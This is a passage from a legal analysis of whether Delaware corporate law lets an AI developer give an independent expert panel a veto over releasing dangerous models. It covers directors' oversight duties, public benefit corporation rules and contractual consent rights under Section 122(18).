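Reliance must also be informed. A law-firm note on Mondaq points out that the statute assumes human expertise, so directors who receive AI-generated analysis should rely on the qualified people who checked it. This could affect the review panel, since developers use AI systems to test other AI systems. The directors should know which of the panel's findings came from automated tests and who checked the results.

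### The duty to watch for danger

Directors also have a duty of oversight, which can make it risky to ignore the panel. Under the Court of Chancery's decision in *Caremark* (1996), directors breach the duty of loyalty if they fail in bad faith to set up any system that reports serious risks to them, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). The rule requires bad faith, so ordinary carelessness is not a breach.

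Stockholders rarely won such cases, but two later rulings let them get past the first stage. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) followed a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell that killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because, on the facts alleged, the board had no committee and no regular process for food safety. In the *Boeing* case (2021), the Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim after two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* explains that courts look harder at a board's conduct when the risk is critical to the company's business.

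An AI developer could hardly deny that dangerous models are such a risk, especially after publishing its own danger threshold. Still, ice cream and airliners are closely regulated. The law professor Pierluigi Matera notes in *Algorithmic Oversight* that judges in the recent decisions put particular weight on highly regulated industries. Delaware judges have been reluctant to treat a bad business risk as an oversight failure when no law was broken. A claim against an AI company's board would therefore be strongest where a statute governs the model's safety.

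The review panel can help the directors meet this duty by giving them information that does not depend on managers who want to ship the product. Its reports also show that the board had a working system. But once the panel refuses approval in writing, the directors cannot later claim that they were not warned. If they release the model without seriously answering the refusal and people are hurt, stockholders will use the refusal as evidence of bad faith. The directors are much safer if they order a second evaluation, ask the engineers to respond to each objection, add safeguards and record why they disagree. Even if they turn out to be wrong, an honest mistake does not breach the duty.

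The panel cannot take over the directors' duty. It reviews only models that the company has placed above the threshold, so somebody else must check that staff are measuring capabilities honestly. Employees may use a powerful model inside the company for months before anyone proposes to release it, and a released model may cause harm that the panel did not foresee. The directors must also supervise the panel. CLS Blue Sky Blog describes signs that a monitoring system has stopped working, such as results that conflict with complaints from regulators or whistleblowers. If the panel approves every model while such complaints accumulate, the board cannot rely on that approval alone.

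Officers have a similar duty within their own areas, under the Court of Chancery's *McDonald's* decision (2023). A head of safety who kept the panel's concerns from the directors could therefore be personally liable.

None of these cases requires a veto. A board meets its oversight duty if it learns of serious risks and responds to them in good faith. A panel without a veto would let the board do both if the panel had full access to the models and a right to address the directors. A stockholder can therefore object to the veto and still accept everything else about the panel.

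### Whose interests the directors may protect

The reason for a veto matters as well as its terms. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, holding back a model because an accident would ruin the company's business is legally much safer than doing so because an accident would hurt people outside the company.

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, tried to change this. He argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so Meta's directors should consider how their decisions affect the whole economy. Institutional investors, most of them broadly diversified, owned 75 per cent of Meta's publicly traded shares. If Meta earned money in ways that harmed other businesses, these investors might lose more on the rest of their holdings than they gained from Meta.

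In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) dismissed the claim because directors owe their duties to the stockholders of their own company, as investors in that company. He compared the harms McRitchie described to smoke from a factory, whose owners profit from polluting if no law makes the factory pay for it. Governments can respond with regulation or taxes, but Laster could not turn the directors' duties into a general duty to protect the economy.

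The ruling does not force directors to release every profitable model. A disaster could bring lawsuits, a government ban and the loss of key staff, and directors may hold a model back for any of those reasons. But these reasons can be too weak when a disaster would be so large that most of the loss would fall outside the company. Suppose a release would earn 8 billion dollars in profit but carries a one per cent chance of a disaster that does 5 trillion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 50 billion dollars. If the company is worth 400 billion dollars, its stockholders can lose no more than that, so their own expected loss is only 4 billion. The release would therefore benefit stockholders in expectation, even though other people would bear most of the much larger expected damage.

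Outside experts would most want to refuse in cases like this one, where directors of an ordinary corporation have the weakest legal reason to agree with them. The directors would still have some discretion, because nobody can calculate such risks precisely and judges do not second-guess honest estimates. But minutes recording that the company will sacrifice its stockholders' interests for the good of humanity would invite a lawsuit. The company's lawyers would prefer to describe the panel as protection for the long-term value of the business. If they limited the panel's mandate to that purpose, however, the experts might have no ground to refuse in the example above.

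Laster pointed out that a company's founders or stockholders can avoid this problem by using the charter to change whose interests the directors serve. The public benefit corporation is a standard way to do this.

### When a veto holder owes duties of its own

The panel would have great influence over the company, and stockholders who lost billions because of the panel's refusal might want to sue the experts. To sue for breach of fiduciary duty, they would have to show that the experts owed them one. Directors and officers owe these duties because of their positions. An outsider generally owes them only if it actually controls the company, or at least the decision in dispute.

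The *Basho* litigation shows how a veto can contribute to control. Basho Technologies was a young database company that regularly needed new money. An investment firm, Georgetown, bought a class of its shares that carried the right to block the company from issuing new stock of equal or higher rank. Georgetown used this right to turn away several other investors. It also delayed payments on a loan it had promised, spread false information and threatened to sue the chief executive. When Basho had almost run out of cash, Georgetown gave the board less than twenty hours to accept a financing that handed it full control, and the company later failed.

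Laster found that Georgetown owed fiduciary duties because it had effectively controlled the decision to accept the financing, and that it could not show the terms were fair. He ordered Georgetown and its head, Chester Davenport, to pay about $17.5 million in damages for the financing. He held them and a Georgetown employee liable for another $2.8 million for what they did afterwards. Davenport appealed, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in a short order by Justice Vaughn (*Davenport v. Basho Technologies HoldCo B, LLC*, 2019).

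Georgetown's control came from its blocking right combined with Basho's desperate need for cash, Georgetown's two board seats, and its pressure on managers and advisers. Laster wrote that a blocking right alone is "highly unlikely" to support a finding of control, and that Georgetown would have owed no duties if it had only refused its consent. The holder of a contractual right is normally free to use it selfishly.

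The five experts hold no shares, choose no directors and lend the company no money. *Basho* suggests that if they review the model and refuse consent, they owe the stockholders nothing beyond what their contract requires. The 2025 amendments to the corporation statute make a claim against them harder still, because a stockholder without a majority of the votes, or the right to elect most of the board, now counts as controlling only if it has at least a third of the votes and real managerial authority.

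The experts' position would weaken if they used the veto to run the company. They might refuse every model until the board dismissed the chief executive, or demand changes to products unrelated to the danger threshold. If the company could not survive without a new release, a stockholder might compare the experts to Georgetown, although they would not have profited from the veto. A charter that transferred the board's power over releases to the panel would also give stockholders a better argument that the panel owes fiduciary duties, because Section 141(a) refers to transferring the board's duties along with its powers.

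Freedom from fiduciary duties makes it easier to recruit experts, who would be unlikely to accept the job if a cautious decision could bankrupt them. But it also means that corporate law does little to stop them from refusing approval carelessly or favouring a competitor that pays one of them. The panel's contract would have to address this, for example by requiring written reasons, banning financial ties to rival developers, and allowing the removal of an expert who breaks the rules. If the board alone decides whether an expert has broken them, it could remove one who is about to refuse approval.

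## What public benefit corporation law changes

Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation in 2013 for companies that want their directors to consider people outside the company as well as stockholders. The rules are in *Public Benefit Corporations*, Sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporation statute. They make it easier for directors to defend a safety veto against a claim that they neglected the stockholders, but help much less against the objection that only the board may decide.

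### Three interests without a ranking

Section 362 requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. A benefit can be a positive effect on people, communities or other interests, or a "reduction of negative effects" on them, but effects on stockholders as stockholders do not count. Section 365(a) requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit.

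The statute does not rank these interests or explain how to weigh them. A PBC board may therefore put safety first, but PBC status does not require it to. OpenAI accepted a stricter standard when it committed to what Delaware's Attorney General called "primacy for safety and security" (Delaware News, 2025).

A broadly worded public benefit could support either side in a dispute over the review panel. Under Anthropic's stated purpose, responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, the experts could argue that a hazardous release endangers humanity, and the directors could reply that the same model will speed up the search for new medicines. A developer that wanted its charter to support the panel could name a narrower benefit, such as reducing the risk that its models help someone cause mass casualties. That benefit would still fit the legal definition and would be harder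 to cite as a reason for releasing the model.

At least every two years, a PBC must report to its stockholders on how it has promoted the stated benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Under Section 366, the board chooses its own objectives and the standards for measuring progress. The report must include both, with factual information based on those standards and an assessment of the results. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it to. They can also require more frequent reports.

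A bylaw could give the review panel a role here by requiring the company to measure its safety work against a standard the panel wrote and to obtain the panel's certification every year. If the panel withheld certification, the company would be in breach of its bylaw and would have to explain itself to stockholders. But the certification concerns how well the company promotes its stated benefit, usually over a past period, and withholding it would not stop the release of a particular model.

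### The board still decides

Section 361 applies the rest of the corporation statute to PBCs, except where the PBC sections add to it or differ from it. Section 141(a) therefore applies to the boards of Anthropic and OpenAI Group as it does to Meta's. Section 365(a) also makes "the board of directors" responsible for managing or directing the business, and requires it to do so in a balanced way. None of the eight PBC sections gives an outsider the power to block a decision.

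Public benefit corporation law requires directors, rather than merely allowing them, to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Stockholders have few ways to enforce that duty. The law leaves the decision with the directors.

A PBC defending its review panel against a Section 141(a) challenge would probably argue that the veto is how it pursues its stated benefit. That is a respectable reason for having a panel, but the argument could hurt the company under the test that Laster set out in the Moelis case. The first step of that test separates commercial contracts from governance arrangements, and the more the company ties the panel to its corporate purpose, the less its agreement to the veto resembles a loan covenant or a supply contract. At the second step, a judge asks how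 much of the directors' judgment the veto removes, and the answer is the same for a PBC as for any other company.

PBC status even gives challengers an extra argument. The statute makes the board responsible for balancing three interests, but if the panel's refusal is final, the panel can overrule the board after considering only whether the model is dangerous. The company could answer that its directors did this balancing when they created the panel, and concluded that all three interests would be better served if they could not change their minds under commercial pressure. That answer is sensible for the directors who made the promise, but less convincing for directors who join the board ten years later and never did that balancing themselves.

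Section 141(a) lets a charter give the board's powers to somebody else, but Section 365(a) has no such exception, and Section 361 gives the PBC sections priority where they differ from the general ones. A stockholder might therefore argue that even a PBC's charter cannot take release decisions away from the board. This reading seems strained, because Section 365(a) is mainly about how directors manage a PBC, and it would be odd if a company lost some of its freedom to design its governance by adopting a public purpose. A careful lawyer would still want to deal with the point before relying on a charter veto.

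### Protection for a board that holds a model back

Section 365(b) contains the main protection for directors. When a decision involves the balance requirement, a director "will be deemed to satisfy" fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders if the director is informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

In the earlier example of a profitable release with a one per cent chance of disaster, people outside the company would bear about 46 billion dollars of the expected damage. PBC directors can take all of that into account, record in the minutes that they did, and agree with the panel's refusal.

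They could also grant the veto for the sake of those people, and say so instead of describing the panel as protection for the business.

*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes Section 365(b) as functioning like a statutory business judgment rule. The existing business judgment rule already protected most honest decisions to withhold a product, so public benefit corporation law mainly adds a wider set of legitimate reasons for such decisions.

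Public benefit corporation law also protects directors who override the panel. Section 365(b) covers them on the same terms if they read the panel's report, consider the danger and conclude that the model's benefits are greater. Under Section 365(c), owning stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest in such a decision, unless it would create one in an ordinary corporation. A director with a large holding of company stock can therefore usually vote for a profitable release and still count as disinterested.

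Section 365(c) also limits directors' personal liability. A charter cannot shield directors from damages for bad faith or disloyalty, but for this purpose a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance the three interests has committed neither, "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". A developer that wants to be taken seriously could use this exception and write a charter that treats a failure to balance as a breach of loyalty. Directors who ignored the public benefit would then risk having to pay damages themselves, which would probably also make directors harder to recruit.

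### The first ruling on PBC directors

For thirteen years, lawyers had to work out most of this from the statute's text. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that there was no direct case law until 29 July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook decided *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*.

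The company in that case, MPower Financing, lends money to international students who want to study in the United States. Glover and Korn (2026) recount in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* that the terms of its loans required it to have $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it had failed to raise new equity. Two investment funds that already held about $109 million of its debt and 25.5 per cent of its stock offered a rescue loan of about $28 million. The deal would also let them convert their older debt into stock at $2.25 a share, compared with the $15.50 at which MPower had sold shares in 2021. Full conversion would leave the funds with about 85 per cent of the company.

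Holders of more than half the stock objected to the deal and demanded a vote, which the chief executive and the company's lawyers also recommended. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a vote. Stockholders who owned about 30 per cent of the stock then sued the committee for breach of fiduciary duty and the funds for aiding and abetting the alleged breach.

The directors of an ordinary corporation would have had to seek the best price for the stockholders under *Revlon* (1986), the leading case on sales of control. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because it would conflict with their duty to balance. He left open whether courts should still examine these deals more closely than usual and ask whether the directors' balancing was within a range of reasonableness.

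Cook did not need to decide that, because the stockholders had to allege facts showing that Section 365(b) did not protect the directors, and they had not done so. They conceded that the committee was disinterested and challenged only its search for a better price. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) explains that Cook treated the condition about sound judgment as a test for waste, meaning a transaction in which the company receives essentially nothing in return. MPower had received money it urgently needed, so he dismissed the case.

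The ruling makes a PBC's promise of a veto easier to defend, because it weakens the comparison with *QVC* and *Omnicare*. Those cases struck down promises that kept directors from pursuing a better price for stockholders, and a PBC board has no duty to put price first. But the broader principle in *QVC*, that directors cannot contract away their fiduciary duties, still applies. A PBC board that wants to escape its promise can argue that it has balanced all three interests again and now thinks it should release the model.

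The experts might also gain some protection if stockholders sued them for aiding and abetting a breach of duty by pressing the directors to grant the veto. Cook reasoned that when Section 365(b) deems a director's duties satisfied, there is no breach for anyone else to have aided. The experts would be covered as long as the directors' decision met the three conditions.

One passage could hurt stockholders who sue over safety. Cook suggested that, under the closer form of review, a complaint must show that directors failed to inform themselves about all three interests. He was answering plaintiffs who had focused only on price. Taken literally, his reasoning would also defeat a stockholder who proved that the board had learned nothing about a model's dangers, as long as the board had studied the profits carefully. A later judge may well read the passage more narrowly, because a board that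 knows about only one of the three interests cannot balance them.

The case offers little guidance on whether a veto is valid. The rescue gave the funds a majority of the board seats and consent rights over new stock, new debt, mergers, charter amendments and changes in management. Sidley lists only fiduciary and aiding-and-abetting claims in the suit, so Cook was not asked to decide whether those consent rights were valid under Section 141(a). The funds were also lenders and large stockholders, unlike the five experts.

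Glover and Korn warn against reading too much into the decision. Cook was ruling on a complaint, before any evidence, and the plaintiffs had made damaging concessions. He noted twice that they had not used their right as stockholders to inspect the company's records before suing. His remarks on several other defences were not necessary to the result, and the Delaware Supreme Court could disagree with him. The only PBC case law available as guidance on AI safety is therefore one early dismissal in a dispute over a student lender's rescue.

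### Who can enforce the balance

Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by another person's use of a dangerous model might sue the developer under ordinary tort law, but could not sue the directors for failing to balance stockholders' financial interests with the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

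Only stockholders can bring that claim. Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own, individually or together, at least 2 per cent of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, owning 2 million dollars' worth is enough when that is less than 2 per cent.

Anthropic's shares closed at $121.04 on 3 December 2026, which valued the company at $1.62 trillion, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026). Because Anthropic is now listed, its stockholders need $2 million of stock to sue, which at that price is 16,524 shares, or about 0.00012 per cent of the company. If Anthropic were still private at the same value, they would need 2 per cent, or $32.4 billion of stock, which is over 16,000 times as much.

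The number of shares a plaintiff needs depends on the stock price. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the stock fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, when a plaintiff would have needed about 27,000 shares. The cost stays at 2 million dollars, which is a small sum for a pension fund and affordable for a well-funded safety charity. A charity planning a derivative suit would have to buy its shares before the decision it objected to, because Section 327 generally bars stockholders from suing over events from before they owned stock.

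The review panel has no standing under these rules because its members own no shares. They could buy some, but they would then profit from the releases they were supposed to judge, and the panel would lose much of the independence the company had advertised. The panel would have to rely on rights in its contract.

Section 367 also makes it easier to sue over the panel's veto than over the board's neglect of its warnings. The section's minimum shareholding applies only to suits to enforce the balancing duty. A stockholder who claims that the veto violates Section 141(a) is not enforcing that duty, so can sue with very few shares. A stockholder who claims that the board gave too little weight to the panel's warnings needs 2 million dollars of stock at a listed company, or 2 per cent at a private one. Even then, the directors can rely on Section 365(b).

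### Leaving the form

PBC status is also easier to give up than it used to be. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) shows that Section 363 once covered the votes and appraisal rights required for certain charter amendments and mergers. An appraisal right lets a stockholder who objects to a change make the company buy the shares at a price set by a court. Glover and Korn explain that amendments in 2020 removed both the supermajority vote for entering or leaving PBC status and the appraisal right for stockholders of companies that became PBCs. These changes also made the form more attractive to conventional companies.

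Section 363 now bans only mergers between PBCs and nonprofit corporations that have no stock. A company can normally give up PBC status through an ordinary charter amendment, approved by holders of a majority of the voting shares. A charter can require more, such as a two-thirds vote. Without such a clause, a board and a bare majority of stockholders who wanted faster releases could remove the public benefit from the charter. The directors would then lose their best justification for following the panel. A veto written elsewhere in the charter would survive until the company amended that provision too, but the directors would have to put stockholders first.

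xAI has already left a similar form, though in Nevada and under different rules. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that xAI set itself up as a Nevada benefit corporation with the aim of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada required a yearly assessment by an outsider and a public report, which is stricter than Delaware's default of a report to stockholders every two years.

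xAI gave up that status on 9 May 2024, a little over a year after Musk founded the company. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites records at Nevada's secretary of state and a CNBC report that brought the change to wider attention in 2025. As late as May 2025, the company's own lawyers still described it as a benefit corporation in a lawsuit. At the time of the change, Musk was suing OpenAI, whose founding mission was to benefit humanity.

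xAI's filing was public, but hardly anyone seems to have looked at it for about a year. The same could happen at a private Delaware company with a few cooperative stockholders. A listed company would have to put the amendment to a stockholder vote, so the public would at least know about it beforehand. Nevada's stricter yearly assessment made no difference because it applied only while xAI chose to remain a benefit corporation.

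### How much the form is worth

Lawyers who advise companies tend to value the freedom that PBC status gives directors. Simmerman and colleagues conclude that an informed, disinterested PBC board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". The law professor Stavros Gadinis gives an example in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Elon Musk as the owner of a public forum, in his view they would have breached their duties by refusing his offer, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a PBC could have taken those doubts into account. By the same reasoning, the directors of an AI developer that is a PBC could give up 2 billion dollars a quarter because they believed the panel.

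The sceptics mainly argue that the directors might not want to. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the same newspaper that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She doubts that people who work among AI enthusiasts would ask the right questions about what benefits the public. The company also chooses how to measure its success, and public benefit is much harder to measure than profit.

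The sceptics have the better argument on the narrower question of whether the form can bind a company to its safety promises. MPower's directors won even though holders of most of the stock had objected, and before anyone examined how the directors had balanced the three interests. A board that released a dangerous model after a well-documented discussion could rely on the same protection. PBC status puts little pressure on directors to be cautious, though it helps those who already want to be.

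There is also little experience with large PBCs. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are publicly traded or plan to be. Those listed before Anthropic, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva, are far smaller, and none has had to give up billions in sales to prevent a catastrophe. Gadinis expects a stock-market listing to make up for some of what the law lacks, since investors and reporters will ask questions that a public company has reason to answer.

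Fan and Nguyen propose changing the law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. This would make it harder for directors to neglect safety. Because directors would sit on the committee, the proposal would avoid the problem with Section 141(a), but it would not give anyone outside the board a veto.

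## Consent rights given by contract

Since August 2024, Delaware law has expressly allowed a company to restrict its board by contract if the other party is a stockholder or about to become one. The five experts on the review panel own no stock, so the company could let a stockholder negotiate a contract that gives the panel its veto, make the panel a stockholder, or sign an ordinary commercial contract with the panel.

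### What Section 122(18) allows

The legislature added Section 122(18) to the corporation statute about five months after Laster struck down the founder's approval rights at Moelis & Company. The section begins "Notwithstanding § 141(a)", so a contract that meets its conditions is not invalid merely because it limits the board's power to manage.

Under Section 122(18), the other party to the contract must be a current or prospective stockholder, or a beneficial owner, meaning someone who has the benefit of shares registered in another person's name. The section sets no minimum holding and does not require voting shares. But the stockholder must make the contract in its capacity as a stockholder. A cloud provider that owns stock and signs a supply contract is acting as a supplier, so Section 122(18) does not apply.

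The company must also receive consideration, which is something of value given in exchange for its promise, and the board determines the minimum. Richards, Layton & Finger (2024), a Delaware law firm, advises that the board need not name a figure if it approves an agreement that clearly gives the company something. The price of new shares would count, and so would a stockholder's promise to act in a certain way. The official synopsis of the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 313* (2024) cites a 2005 case about News Corporation, in which the court thought a board policy might bind the company if stockholders had relied on it when they voted to move the company to Delaware. An AI developer that needed votes for a similar move could offer the panel's veto in exchange. It could not simply announce the veto and rely on Section 122(18), which does not cover promises for which the company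 receives nothing.

In return, the company may promise not to take a stated action, or to take it only with somebody's consent. It may also promise that other people, including its directors, will or will not do something. If those people don't act as promised, only the company is liable. The drafters left the older law, including *Abercrombie*, in place for contracts that would punish directors personally or make them parties.

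A contract term is unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter or if Delaware law would forbid it in a charter. A charter that merely repeats the rule that the board manages the business does not conflict with a consent right. However, the Delaware General Assembly explained that a charter can deny the company the power to make such contracts under Section 122(18). If the company signed one anyway, Section 124 would let a stockholder ask a court to stop the company from performing it.

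Public benefit corporations (PBCs) face a further complication because Section 122(18) overrides Section 141(a) but does not mention Section 365(a), which requires a PBC's board to balance three interests when managing the business. A consent right does not conflict with Delaware law merely because a statute empowers the board to take the action. That probably answers an objection based on the board's *power* under Section 365(a). It is a weaker answer to a stockholder who argues that the veto prevents directors from carrying out their *duty* to balance the three interests, so a careful PBC would have the panel consider all three before refusing consent.

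The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* also applies its new rules to contracts that companies signed before 1 August 2024. It excludes lawsuits already pending on that date, so the Moelis case continued under the old law.

### An investor who bargains for the panel

The other party to the contract must be a stockholder, but the person or body whose consent is required need not be. The consent may come from "1 or more persons or bodies", which "may include" the board, individual directors and stockholders. "May include" normally introduces examples rather than a complete list, and even these examples go beyond stockholders, because directors need not own shares. A challenger could reply that everyone listed already has a place in the company's governance, while the five experts have none. That reading is possible but strained, because the legislature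 also wrote that the examples do not limit what the parties may agree.

Suppose a charitable foundation plans to buy $500 million of new stock. As a prospective stockholder, it can insist that the company release no model over the danger threshold without the panel's written consent. Once the board approves the agreement and the foundation pays, the panel has a veto under Section 122(18), even though none of its members owns a share.

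The agreement should define "release", since the company might otherwise offer the model to a few hundred large customers and call that a test. It should provide for vacancies on the panel and state that silence is not consent. The foundation can sue if the company breaks its promise, but the experts are not parties, so the agreement should expressly give them a right to enforce it too.

A more serious weakness is that the foundation can waive the promise. A company that forgoes $2 billion a quarter could afford to offer the foundation $1 billion to cancel the clause. The foundation's trustees could do a lot of good with the money and might feel obliged to take it. An ordinary investment fund would probably need less persuading, because the release would raise the value of its shares. The company could make the promise harder to buy back by signing the same agreement with several foundations,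 each with its own right to enforce it. It could also agree that no amendment takes effect without the panel's consent.

The foundation may also sell its shares. Section 122(18) does not expressly end a contract when the stockholder sells, but a court might be reluctant to let a former investor keep control over releases. The agreement should at least state whether the right ends, stays with the foundation or passes to the buyer.

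### A panel with one share

The panel could instead try to qualify by buying a share itself. One share is enough under the wording of Section 122(18), and would have cost about $121 at Anthropic's closing price on 3 December 2026. The experts would probably set up a small nonprofit to own the share, so that the contract would not depend on five individuals.

However, if the nonprofit bought its share on the stock exchange, the money would go to the seller and not to the company. The nonprofit would have to buy a new share from the company or give the company something else, such as a promise never to sell. The experts' reviewing work is less suitable as consideration, because they would do it as contractors and not as stockholders.

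Even with a new share, a judge might doubt that someone who pays $121 for control over $2 billion a quarter is really contracting as a stockholder. The panel's best answer is that the legislature set no minimum consideration and left that decision to the board. That argument may well succeed, but the foundation with $500 million at stake would be a much safer choice.

The share would also create a problem of independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating". Nobody would change a safety judgment over one share, but the panel would still fail that standard. A share without economic rights would avoid the conflict. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes several such classes, including those for the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its founders. But a charter has to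 create such a class, and a company willing to amend its charter for the panel could put the veto in the charter too.

### The dispute over the amendment

Fenwick's *Delaware Adopts Important Amendments to Its General Corporation Law* (2024) describes Section 122(18) as perhaps the most controversial of that year's changes. A commentary on JD Supra quotes critics who feared that it would hand the board's power to "powerful shareholders" and "hollow out" Section 141(a). Their concern is understandable because a board can sign a contract under Section 122(18) without the stockholder vote that a charter amendment ordinarily needs, and the other stockholders must accept the result.

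Supporters replied that the legislature was restoring normal practice. An article in the National Law Review says the amendment again allows the "customary use" of stockholder agreements. Stradley Ronon's *Delaware Legislature Adopts Controversial DGCL Amendments* makes a similar point about the uncertainty after the court's rulings, and reports a contentious debate between corporate lawyers and the bill's opponents. The House passed the bill 34 to 7, according to LegiScan's *DE SB313* (2024).

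Directors' fiduciary duties are a better defence of a safety panel's veto than custom, because companies do not usually give such panels a veto. Directors owe these duties when they sign the contract and again when they decide whether to perform or break it. Stockholders may also inspect agreements made under Section 122(18), according to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack.

The critics mainly worried that large investors might use approval rights for their own benefit, and five experts with no financial stake are unlikely to do that. But the point about the other stockholders still applies, because the company could lose $2 billion of revenue a quarter under a contract they never voted on.

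### A reviewer without stock

If the company contracts directly with experts who own no stock, it must rely on its general power to make contracts under Section 122(13). The Delaware General Assembly noted in 2024 that companies may "continue to rely" on this power when they deal with people who are not contracting as stockholders, even for the kinds of promises that Section 122(18) covers. This helps the panel because it shows that the legislature did not think only investors could hold consent rights. But Section 122(13) does not override Section 141(a), so the contract would still have to qualify as a commercial agreement under the Moelis test or survive a Section 141(a) challenge as a governance arrangement.

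The company should buy something from the experts so that the contract is commercial. Suppose they run a nonprofit laboratory that tests AI models and licenses a certification mark, as laboratories do for electrical goods. The company pays for the tests and may advertise approved models with the mark. In exchange, it promises that for three years it will not release any model over the threshold if the laboratory has refused to certify it.

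The laboratory would have an interest in enforcing that promise because its mark would lose value if customers saw the same company selling models that had failed the tests. A stockholder could object that the laboratory only needs the company to stop displaying the mark, not to withhold the model. The laboratory might answer that the public associates its mark with the whole company. That commercial argument is plausible, and the founder of Moelis & Company had no comparable argument.

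The contract should give the laboratory a right to refuse and little else. Since 2024, Section 122(5) has expressly made contracts with agents who act on the company's behalf subject to Section 141(a), to the extent that section applies. A laboratory that set release dates or gave orders to engineers could look like such an agent, while one that only tests a model and gives or refuses consent has a better claim to be acting for itself.

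### What a court could order

If the contract is valid and the company releases the model despite the panel's refusal, damages would cover only what the experts themselves had lost. If the company also stops paying the five experts, who each earn $200,000 a year, they lose $1 million over a year. With revenue of $2 billion a quarter, the company takes in that much in a little over an hour. A foundation that bargained for the panel would have trouble showing any loss, since its shares in the company might rise after the release.

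The experts would therefore ask for specific performance, a court order that makes a party do what it promised. Here, the order would be an injunction against the release. Delaware judges generally require a valid and clear contract, a claimant ready to meet its own obligations, and a loss that money cannot repair. They also weigh the hardship the order would cause against the harm of refusing it.

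The experts' lack of financial loss helps them here because it shows that damages would not give them what the company promised. Both sides can support this argument by including a clause agreeing that a release without consent would cause irreparable harm. Delaware judges often give weight to such clauses, though they do not have to.

The experts would find it harder to show that the balance of hardship favors them. The company could prove its lost revenue with a spreadsheet, while the experts might have only days to explain why the model is dangerous. They would need test results that the company controls, and permission to show them to the judge in confidence. Unless the contract gave them rights to both, they could lose even if their refusal was sound.

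It helps that the company promised *not* to do something. A court cannot order a company to complete a transaction that lacks legally required stockholder approval, but withholding a model requires no such approval. The directors' fiduciary duties remain an obstacle, because the Delaware General Assembly preserved the courts' power to refuse or limit relief on fiduciary grounds, even when the claimant asks only for money. An unwilling board could therefore still argue, citing *QVC*, that no contract can require directors to act against their duties.

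### Fixing the cost of a breach

The parties could agree in advance on a sum, called liquidated damages, that the company must pay if it releases a model without consent. Courts enforce such a clause if the loss was hard to estimate when the parties signed and the sum was a reasonable forecast of it. If the sum is out of proportion to any likely loss and serves to frighten the company into keeping its promise, it is a penalty, and courts will not enforce it.

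Under this rule, a sum large enough to deter the company is likely to be an unenforceable penalty. Harm to the experts' reputations is hard to estimate, so a court might accept a figure of a few million dollars, but $2 billion would not be a reasonable estimate. The public might suffer losses that large, but liquidated damages compensate the other party to the contract, and the experts do not bear the public's losses.

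The Delaware General Assembly relaxed this rule in 2024, but only for mergers. Its amendment to Section 261 lets a merger agreement set "penalties or consequences" for a party that fails to perform, regardless of the ordinary law on penalties. Section 122(18) has no equivalent and refers only to the remedies available under the law that governs the contract. Choosing another state's law may not help, because Delaware law still applies if the internal affairs rule requires it.

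The foundation could get more leverage by paying its $500 million in five yearly instalments, each conditional on the company's having respected every refusal. Withholding payment for a promise the company had broken is easier to defend than a penalty. Still, $100 million a year is not much compared with $2 billion a quarter.

A supplier of computing power could threaten the company with far more harm if it had the right to end its contract after an unapproved release. Without that supplier, the company might be unable to serve the model at all. But the supplier would have to be willing to end the contract, and it would probably earn money from the release.

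### Ending or changing the contract

Many service contracts let either side end the contract on notice. If the company can do so on 90 days' notice, it can give notice the day the panel refuses and release the model about three months later. The veto would then delay the release and cost the company roughly $2 billion in revenue, but would not prevent the release.

The parties could keep every refusal in force after the contract ends, or allow the company to leave only when a fixed term expires. Either option adds legal risk, because Laster treated a long duration and a difficult exit as signs of a governance arrangement. The experts' right to resign might be valuable because using it would warn the public. But the contract would have to bar releases while the panel has no members, or resigning would remove the only people who could refuse.

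The parties to a contract can also change it whenever they agree to. If the experts are parties, the company needs their agreement. But if two companies create a panel for their own purposes and give its members no rights, they can abolish it together, as Microsoft and OpenAI appear to have done in April 2026.

### The expert panel on AGI

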